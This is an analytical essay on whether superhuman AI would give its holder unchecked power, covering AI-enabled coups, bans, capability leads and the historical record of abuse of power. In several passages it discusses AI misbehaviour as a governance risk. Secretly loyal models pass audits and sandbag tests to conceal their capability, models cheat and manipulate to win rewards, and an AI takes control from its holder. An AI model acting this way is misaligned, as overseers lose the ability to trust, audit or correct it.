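# Whether AI developers can be trusted with superhuman AI, and whether a ban could prevent the problem

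## The two questions and the terms they need

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but some of the largest technology companies are trying. Common Dreams reported that Alexander Wang, the head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs division, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". Much of the debate concerns the danger that such a system might escape human control. Even if it doesn't, the company, government or person giving it orders might become too powerful for anyone else to restrain.

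Could the rest of the world trust anyone with a superhuman AI? If not, could a legal ban or global surveillance keep everyone from building one? These questions are connected because a ban needs an enforcer, the state or international body that detects and punishes breaches. An enforcer able to stop every company and government on earth would itself hold a great deal of power, and people would have to trust it too.

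### The argument in premises

1. Someone can build a superintelligence.
2. It would give its holder, the person or group whose instructions it follows, power that others cannot check.
3. People with unchecked power often abuse it.
4. So the world must find a trustworthy holder, or divide the power, or make sure that nobody builds the system.

Forecasts relevant to premise 1 have shortened quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, within a decade. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026) expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trends that link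 computing power to capability hold for another year or two. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is both well informed and an interested party. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, sees no risk of superintelligence and thinks the danger comes from the people who control existing technology.

The fast route to superintelligence would be an intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems help with engineering and research, and the resulting systems are better at creating the next generation. They add that the same can happen in chip design and manufacturing. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. People use a related term, recursive self-improvement,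 in two ways. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human intervention. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, applies it to any AI that contributes to more advanced versions of itself, and by that definition it has already begun.

Premise 2 starts from the fact that rulers today need other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot antagonise its police, intelligence services and army too far, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The people in those services can also refuse particular orders. If AI systems did the policing and the fighting, both restraints would weaken. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that in the extreme,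 one country, one company or even one person could end up with almost all global power. A lead in capability large enough to let its owner dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage.

Some analysts doubt that such a lead is attainable. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that rival states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to erase any lead. These objections concern power between states and offer little reassurance to citizens whose own ruler no longer needs soldiers, so premise 2 could be false between states and still be true within a country.

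The word "often" in premise 3 allows for people whom power would not corrupt. The argument requires only that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. Voters, courts or rivals can sometimes remove an ordinary ruler who turns out badly, but if premise 2 is true, nobody could remove whoever controlled superhuman AI.

Of the ways out in step 4, dividing the power is usually proposed through competition. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* favours a market in which many companies can succeed, partly because competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But power split among a handful of firms is still quite concentrated, and an intelligence explosion inside one of them could end the split.

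Step 4 arguably leaves out the possibility that a developer could build a superintelligence that takes orders from nobody and acts on values its makers gave it. The system would have no holder, but its makers would have chosen those values for everyone else, so the question would again be whether they can be trusted. The commentator Zvi reports in his December 2026 digest, *AI #197*, that many participants in the debate opposed handing the future to AI even if it were aligned, and that many people also expected strong pressure to do so once a superintelligence existed.

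### Why solving alignment leaves the problem standing

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its holder intends. The holder's aims need not be good, so a system could be perfectly aligned with someone who means to abolish elections. Progress on alignment might even make that person bolder by reducing the risk that the system would act against him.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems internally, describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system. Nobody oversees them properly, and eventually some of them begin to use the system to consolidate power and pursue personal objectives. If they then seized the government, that would be an AI-enabled coup, meaning an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Conventional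 coups need many conspirators, any of whom may reveal the plot or back out.

The group could direct an AI system covertly through a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into the system to serve one person or group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar comparing such a system to a human spy who pretends to serve the law while working for someone else. They add that, unlike human spies, a few compromised systems could produce an entire AI workforce with the same loyalty.

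In an AI takeover there is no human winner. Christiano and Wiblin published the lectures of November 2026 in which Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, set out what he means by the term. AI systems pursue goals and call the shots on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, the US president included, would be as ineffective as a private citizen against the US military. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He is candid that this is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model or comparable past event behind it. (He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.)

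Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy with itself at the top, and that a superintelligence that escaped control might become "the hierarch". In either case, most of humanity would be subject to a power it could not remove. But an AI takes over because alignment has failed, while a holder takes over with the help of an AI that obeys. Better training methods therefore reduce the chance of an AI takeover but do nothing to restrain a holder. That requires legal and institutional limits on who may give which orders, and outsiders who can see what orders people have given. Because a holder would be human, the history of human rulers is also far more informative about holders than about AIs.

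The distinction is not always clear. Inspectors who look for hidden goals in a model could find a secret loyalty as well as a goal that nobody intended. Someone who uses AI to attempt a coup because most people would oppose him has few people to supervise the AI, so the attempt could leave the AI in control. OpenAI adds that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The holder of such a system may command it in name only.

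### What people mean by a ban

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing a class of AI, either permanent or in force until stated conditions are met. Proposals differ a good deal in what they would prohibit.

A ban on research would forbid work such as devising new training methods and testing them in small experiments. It would be the broadest ban and very hard to police, because a good idea and a modest computer leave little for an inspector to find. A ban on training large models would instead limit compute, the processing used to train or run AI. Engineers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and large amounts of it require chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can look for. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability. As methods improve, developers get more capable models from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit constrains capability less.

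A ban on superintelligence prohibits systems based on what they can do, so weaker systems stay legal, including very useful ones. It is hard to apply in time because a developer may not know how capable a model will be until after training it. Whichever version of a ban a government chose, it would need verification, the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

A pause is a temporary halt to some AI development. It can be voluntary. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. A pause can also accompany a ban, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress. A slowdown is weaker than a pause or a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants it to slow.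 According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, one of his suggestions is that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. OpenAI proposes an evolving limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. This would amount to a conditional ban if a legislature made it law, although OpenAI does not call it one.

### Frontier AI in late 2026

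A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all American, as the main contenders in October 2026. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the US lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in April and attributed it to roughly ten times as much compute. In September the heads of the four American companies publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, but the releases continued. By mid-November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable on one broad index of capability, and Google had a new model called Neon. Anthropic went public on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training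 its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams contrasted the delay with demands from members of Congress for an outright ban.

People disagree about how much AI research AI now does. At Anthropic, research appears to have sped up, but by an uncertain amount, and people still direct the work. Rai reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Anthropic also says that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), though none of the measured work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. It estimates that the company's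 benchmark scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, that models from all developers together give 1.4, and that METR's view that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up is a guess. Staff with access to the best internal model said that it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic was poor evidence of the level of risk. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees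 that AI is speeding up the research but says that it is hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, while the investor Ben Horowitz holds that four conditions for models to build better successors remain unmet.

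### The evidence and its limits

Nobody can observe a superintelligence or anyone who controls one, so all the evidence on whom to trust is indirect. Theoretical arguments and game models show what follows from assumptions about rivals, leads and incentives, but no model can establish whether those assumptions fit the world.

History offers examples of rulers who held real power for decades, but all of them depended on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Few came to power by chance, so it is hard to separate how power changed them from what they were already like. Psychologists can avoid this problem by assigning power at random in a laboratory, but the power they assign is usually minor and brief.

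The promises and conduct of AI developers are direct evidence about those most likely to hold superhuman AI. But courts, competitors, employees and journalists can still punish a developer that breaks a promise, so good behaviour now is weak evidence of good behaviour without those checks. Surveys measure whether the public trusts developers and would support a ban, but not whether developers deserve that trust or whether support for a ban would last once people began to lose something because of it.

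The closest evidence on whether a ban is feasible is the record of earlier bans on dangerous technologies, including who cheated and who detected it. That evidence is weaker when the banned technology was less like software in cost, visibility and usefulness. Engineers can also test verification and surveillance methods directly to learn whether an inspector would notice a forbidden training run, though no technical test can show how an inspector would use the power to look everywhere.

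## The theoretical case that control brings near-absolute power

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate all the others. He argued that whether any project gets such a lead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, relative to the gaps between competing projects. If the change takes days and the projects are months apart, one project finishes before the next has started. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. Bostrom thought a change lasting months or a few years could turn out either way, so his account doesn't settle many of the scenarios people now debate.

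Someone with a decisive advantage might not use it. Bostrom's comparison is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and could perhaps have forced a new world order on everyone else, but didn't. However, bombs alone would not have been enough to govern the world in 1946. American leaders would also have needed millions of soldiers and officials willing to go along with the plan. Much of the theoretical case about AI and power concerns what would happen if a leader no longer needed those people's cooperation.

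### Why rulers have needed other people

Power, in a definition that Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts from the sociologist Max Weber, is an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. No ruler has ever had much of it alone. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, traces political power back to force, and force has always meant soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy behind them. Taxes pay for all of it, and taxes come from people who work and who have to be willing to pay. Hence David Hume's remark, which Ball quotes, that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. (Ball works on this problem at OpenAI but wrote the essay in his own name.)

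Machines could replace each of these supports. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers, software could do most of what a ministry does, and a state could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of taxing wages. Ball worries that people would then have little or no bargaining power, even if they kept voting.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much labour AI could supply to a single company. If by 2030 an AI system needs about as much computation as a human brain to do the same work, a large AI company could run between one and ten billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, roughly five times as many as an employee, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about efficiency, which could easily be wrong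 by a factor of a hundred, but even then the company would have more labour than most countries. Physical work is further from being automated, because robots are still far from matching people at every task. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production might bring this below $1.

A leader might need to automate only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join plots, partly because each expects the others to refuse. That obstacle would not exist with robots under a single command. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Eventually the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him. This would arguably be the biggest break from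 history, since a dictator's own ministers and guards have always been able to turn on him.

Whoever controls superhuman AI would still need people to run power stations and chip factories until robots could do it, and the few people who know how might be in a good position to bargain. So control could lead to near-absolute power gradually, with some checks weakening much sooner than others.

### How a small group could take power

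Forethought describes three conditions that would make a coup much easier: AI systems that openly obey an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. All three require AI far more capable than any that existed when the study appeared in April 2025.

An organization can end up with AI that openly obeys its leader without anyone having plotted it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The system would then build a hidden back door for the chief executive if no law forbade it, though a human engineer might have refused. In another scenario, an army facing a possible war buys robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of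 state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict.

A rule that military AI must always obey the law would be hard to apply, because heads of state have legitimate authority over armies, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the legislature may disagree about what is legal. The AI may also know too little about the situation to tell. It would have to follow orders reliably enough to be useful in a war, yet refuse to help with a coup. Forethought notes that today's military AI leaves the legal judgement to a human operator. An autonomous soldier would have to make that judgement itself and sometimes stand by it against a general who insisted that the order was lawful. Generals may not want to buy such a system. Even if they did, a leader with a very capable AI adviser could draft orders that look lawful.

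Even if governments solved this problem and every system they bought put the law first, someone could still get around the rule with a secret loyalty. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading developer is most likely to try this, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also do so. The executive would start by replacing the company's researchers with AI systems that obeyed him. He would tell those systems to train the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty to its successors. After a few generations, an army would buy a weapons system that these models had helped design, test it, find nothing wrong and deploy it.

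When Forethought wrote, planting a secret loyalty in a major model would have been very hard. Researchers had trained models that deceived users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and doing this in a major model would have taken many people, any of whom might talk. Automated research removes the need for those people. Detection methods will also improve, so an inspector might still find the loyalty. But the developer's models may be better than the inspector's, and the developer decides how much of the training data and the model's inner workings the inspector can see. Even if an army inspects a product carefully before buying it, the systems that built the product may have been disloyal for years and can help it pass.

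Both kinds of loyalty are most dangerous once governments and armies rely on AI. A person with exclusive access to the strongest systems could be dangerous before then, because those systems could plan, hack and design weapons for one side only. If everyone had equally good AI, factions could keep each other in check. Forethought expects access to narrow for several reasons. The cost of training keeps rising, so fewer companies can afford it, and a government worried about spies might merge the remaining projects into one. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Executives can demand unrestricted and unmonitored access by arguing that it makes them more productive, and once AI does the research, few remaining employees may have any reason to use the best model. If the model were also secretly loyal, it could deliberately do badly on tests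 so that outsiders would not learn how capable it was.

Forethought's main fictional example combines all of this. In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development under a single project and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He starts to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. On the advice of an AI only he can consult, he has every later system built with a hidden loyalty to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to find it. The US military soon relies on these systems, and when the president moves towards war, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House.

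Reeves needs a lot to go right. He must have authority that nobody reviews and a project with no human staff left, and the army must buy everything from one supplier when no rival is good enough to check the product. But the story is hard to dismiss, mainly because each of these conditions has an ordinary motive, such as secrecy or speed, that involves no wish to help a dictator.

There are other ways to gain military force. A head of state could give orders to robots that obey him, or a group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could seize control of the army's machines. A group could also secretly build its own arsenal. Only this last route would work against an army that had not automated. An elected leader may not need force at first, because AI could help him watch opponents, spread propaganda and find gaps in the constitution until elections no longer threatened him.

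### How a lead of months grows

Exclusive access lasts only as long as the lead does. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that when AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability. Take two developers on the same path, one of them *L* months behind the other, and suppose that capability doubles every *D* months. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's, is

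$$R = 2^{L/D}$$

| Capability doubles every | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

Seven months is Transformer's estimate, from April 2026, of the American lead over China.

A developer can move from the top row to the bottom one without increasing its lead in time. Suppose both developers double their capability once a year until AI can take over the research, and once a month after that. When the leader reaches that point, it is 1.26 times as capable as the follower. The follower gets there four months later, by which time the leader has doubled four more times and is 16 times as capable. The ratio then stays at 16 if both continue at the monthly rate, and keeps growing if progress keeps getting faster.

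The example leaves out most of what might close the gap, such as the follower stealing from the leader, hiring its staff or studying its products. It also assumes that the leader does nothing to hold the follower back and that growth continues. If the leader hit a limit on chips or ideas, the follower would catch up, and the lead might prove to be of little value. Finally, the example treats capability as one quantity that can double, which no existing benchmark quite measures. Sixteen times as much research might produce a decisive weapon or just much the same weapon a little sooner.

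Progress so far has not come close to the bottom row. METR estimates that work at Anthropic has sped up by roughly a factor of two. If that meant capability doubled every six months instead of every year, a developer with a four-month lead would have 1.59 times the capability of its nearest rival, which is too little to dominate the world. Cotra's case depends on what happens after "AI research parity", her term for roughly the point at which AI is as good as people at AI research. She says the outcome depends heavily on how fast capability grows from there.

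### The estimates of November 2026

A few people have tried to estimate how likely such concentrated power is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post that Forethought's newsletter also carried, gives the most explicit numbers, including a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

That would be a drastic change from the present. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that power is already very unequal. The three richest men own about $1 trillion between them, and nearly six billion people have no free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so even the strongest have to deal with many others.

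More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler presumably has the easier job, since he has already dealt with domestic opponents and only has to win the race. In the other, the elected head of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. The company has the AI systems, and the politician can stop the state from interfering. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. This figure is low mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

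The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Someone who saw a 50% chance of both happening would get about 12% from that scenario, plus whatever probability the other scenarios added. The limit of 25 people also excludes rule by a few hundred oligarchs, even though life under either might be much the same for most citizens.

nonplus acknowledges that these are guesses. The ranges are wide, and the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can keep the guesses consistent, but it can't make them better informed. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it rests on a reason others can check, which is that governments, unlike companies, have armies. If that reason doesn't hold, the 8% is too low.

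### Concentration without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without anyone trying to seize it, unlike in the scenarios above. They think institutions have served human interests fairly well because economies and states could not thrive without people. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs, managers and officials face pressure to use less human labour, and competitors displace those who refuse. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, or even content.

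Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would notice and stop this, because each part of society affects the others. If citizens used the state to protect their jobs, for instance, companies that profit from replacing them would spend some of those profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and each success would bring them more money for the next campaign. People could eventually lose their influence for good, quite possibly without any human gaining it.

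Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's coup study, told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025 that a small elite could gain control over the world's political and economic decisions gradually as well as through deliberate power grabs. In a scenario from the interview, a future America still holds elections, and the candidate who promises the nicest material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

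AI might also strengthen citizens. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes both an Orwellian scenario and a hopeful one, in which cheap AI agents could check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. Such checking now takes time and expertise. Making it easier would improve elections, but that would help people less if elections no longer decided anything important. The benefit therefore probably has to come early, while voters can still use what they learn to protect their position.

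### Four objections

Competing developers may be too close together for any of them to dominate. Cotra, writing in June 2026, accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years, with fairly interchangeable products. She replies that a lead of a few months could be enough if AI took over the research. The objection becomes stronger if secrets leak. In the interview summarised in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that if a developer built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there would be a good chance of someone stealing the system or the techniques behind it. Such a theft could suddenly eliminate the developer's lead. But the thief Zvi's summary mentions is China, so the likely result is that two parties would have the technology instead of one, and neither would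 need its own citizens any more than before.

A second objection is that governments can use police and courts to seize or stop a company, and can cut off its electricity if necessary. Cotra answers that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Banks would need it to detect fraud by other AI systems, and armies would need it against AI-run armies. If one company's AI became far better than all the rest, the police and the military might have to rely on that company alone. As she puts it, "we might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company might instead keep its best system off the market and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

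Her answer works only if the government waits too long. Officials who act while the company is 1.26 times ahead can win easily, and nonplus gives a low figure for company-only routes because he or she assumes officials would see the danger in time. They might miss it, since a company can hide what its internal models can do. But executives would take an enormous risk by counting on that, and a government that already feared AI companies would presumably be watching.

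Even if the government wins, it would then hold the power itself. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the executive branch might then control what values the models had. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei similarly told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. So this objection is a good reason to worry less about chief executives, but it does rather little to reduce the overall worry.

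A third objection is that physical production is slow. An AI can write a design in an afternoon, but someone still has to get the metal and build the factory. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks that seizing hard power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest, and that talk of takeovers may distract from nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled military AI. But he is writing about AI systems that act on their own, and a person who controls an AI starts with advantages that a rogue AI lacks, including a legal identity and possibly the command of an army.

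The need for factories is a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to build a private arsenal, but not to someone who hijacks weapons the state has already bought, or to a commander-in-chief whose robots obey him. Both still have to wait for the army to automate, which could take many years of procurement. Slow production is therefore mostly a reason to expect the danger later than the software alone would suggest, and it also gives governments time to set rules for military AI.

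The most fundamental objection is that a superintelligence would take power from whoever held it rather than grant them power, as Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025). If he is right, no person would hold the power, so there would be nobody to trust or distrust with it. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano gives some evidence for taking this seriously. He says that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

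Forethought's study allows for this. A would-be dictator might unknowingly use a deceptive AI, and his coup might succeed until the AI took over from him. The 23% estimate, by contrast, assumes this problem doesn't arise. Aguirre's argument might deter some power-seekers, since anyone who believed it would have no reason to try. The people racing to build the system evidently don't believe it, or they think somebody worse will build it first.

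Whoever controls a superhuman AI could also give up that power voluntarily. Obsolete quotes an Axios report that executives elsewhere object to a view they consider common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied that he does not believe this. Zvi opposes a handover but thinks that once a superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way.

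The objection about loss of control is the most serious of the four for the claim that control brings near-absolute power, because if it is correct, nobody would have control. The other three would mostly change who is likely to get the power, or when.

### Proposals to divide the power

Ball doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions of people would also be badly balanced. He writes that the American founders tried to set ambition against ambition so that nobody could dominate the rest. Most proposals for AI follow the same idea. Forethought's are the most detailed, and consist of rules for legitimate use, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the best systems.

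The rules would apply to both people and AI systems. AI in government should not serve partisan interests, armies should buy from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The systems themselves should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. But the people most tempted to break such rules are often the ones who can change them, and Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that a leader cannot remove all of them alone, and that many leaders would never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. It also thinks that powerful people have good reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows who will end up with the most power. That is a fair argument for acting early, but it gets weaker as one of them gains a lead, because that person has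 more to lose from the rules and less to fear from everyone else.

A good auditor would need to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Forethought wants several independent groups to do this, with security strong enough to resist the company's own senior executives. A charter or a board might also restrain those executives, but only if board members knew what was going on. Even with full access, an auditor with weaker AI than the developer might find nothing and certify a disloyal system as safe. This could be worse than no audit, because an army would trust the system more. Audits are most useful when several developers have similarly capable AI and can lend auditors models as good as the one being inspected.

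Keeping developers similarly capable would help, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to engineer precisely, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She prefers to require companies to sell any model that they use internally. Nobody could then keep the best AI to themselves, and the public would find out what it could do. But the same rule would put the most dangerous hacking tools on sale as soon as a company's staff had them, and Forethought expects developers to keep such capabilities from the public for a long time on safety grounds. Access would also be unequal, because a company running a million copies of a model in its own data centres has little to fear from a customer who can afford ten. Forethought proposes a narrower form of sharing, with several independent stakeholders, which is safer but requires someone to choose them.

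Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. Amodei told CBS that a combination of democratically elected governments might provide "some kind of joint governance", though he was unsure about handing the company over and thought it would take years. No single president could then command the system, but several governments may be slow to agree, and the company would keep building in the meantime.

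Both of Cotra's proposals need a third party to verify that companies comply. The verifier would need access to every frontier developer, including the models that the developer most wanted to hide, and enough technical skill to understand what it found. Another reader of her essay, Nate Sharpe, asked whether it might be better to try to prevent AI from reaching research parity, which would avoid the trade-offs that come after it.

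## The historical record of unchecked power

No ruler has held the kind of power that superhuman AI might give its holder, but some have come much closer than others. What they did is the best available evidence on whether people with unchecked power often abuse it.

### Killings by governments

The political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to count everyone governments murdered in the twentieth century. He used the term "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government's agents, including genocide, political murder, deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. *20th Century Democide*, the first chapter of his 1994 book *Death by Government*, puts the total for 1900 to 1987 at almost 170 million, over four times his figure for battle deaths in the same period.

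To get this number, he collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources. He worked out a low and a high figure for each of 219 regimes and groups, chose a cautious value in between, and added up the results. He thought the true total could conceivably be near 360 million. Totalitarian governments accounted for about 138 million of the 170 million and democracies for about 1%. Rummel concluded that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." The Khmer Rouge killed the largest share of their own people, over 31% of Cambodians in less than four years.

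Rummel's explanation is that the elite in a free country find it hard to agree on a massacre. Politicians and officials also belong to churches, unions, parties and businesses with different interests, and anyone who objects can go to a newspaper. When democracies did kill civilians in large numbers, the victims were mostly foreigners in wartime, and Rummel says those responsible hid it. The British government, for instance, told the House of Commons that it was bombing military targets in German cities when its policy was to hit workers' homes.

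Other scholars trust the ranking of regimes more than the totals. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) found the figures for communist Yugoslavia much too high and said they came largely from hearsay and highly biased writers. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, which doesn't work if the sources mostly exaggerate. Rummel responded, but Dulić complained in *A Reply to Rummel* that Rummel had avoided the central issue of source quality. In *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide*, the genocide scholar Barbara Harff (2017) repeats her earlier criticism that Rummel nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses, though she admires the work and says nobody can collect unimpeachable data on this subject. Her own first estimates for Cambodia ranged from 1.9 to 3 million deaths, but she lowered them after reading a CIA demographic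 study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

Errors of this size probably don't change the order, since Rummel's lowest total for authoritarian governments is above his highest for democracies, and his lowest for totalitarian governments is above his highest for authoritarian ones. His later revision matters more. His website, also called *20th Century Democide*, gives 262 million for the whole century, after he added 38 million deaths in Mao's famine of 1958–62 and 50 million in European and other colonies. If the colonial powers that held free elections at home were responsible for even half of the colonial deaths, the democratic share would rise from 1% to about a tenth. This arguably supports Rummel's principle while weakening the case for his remedy, since voters in Paris or London did little to protect people in Africa who had no vote.

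Harff disagrees mainly about causes, calling a regime's power a permissive condition for mass killing rather than the root cause. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Democratic Sri Lanka, facing a rebellion in 1989–90, let military squads kill between 13,000 and 30,000 people. Still, in a statistical model she published in 2003, the collapse of a state was three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder under an autocracy as under a democracy when other risk factors were present.

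A ruler whose superhuman AI put them beyond any threat might lack one usual motive for mass killing, the fear of losing power, but could still kill in pursuit of an ideology. Harff cites research that finds massacres most likely when new leaders suppress opponents after a sudden change of power, or when a regime faces a serious armed challenge. Her own work adds regimes that rest on an ethnic minority. In all of these cases the rulers had reason to fear for their position. But Harff attributes the greatest death tolls, those of the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. A secure ruler could want to do that just as much as an insecure one, and would find it easier.

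### What rulers owe their supporters

Most bad government involves no massacre. A ruler can take the country's money and neglect everyone else. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues explain this by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

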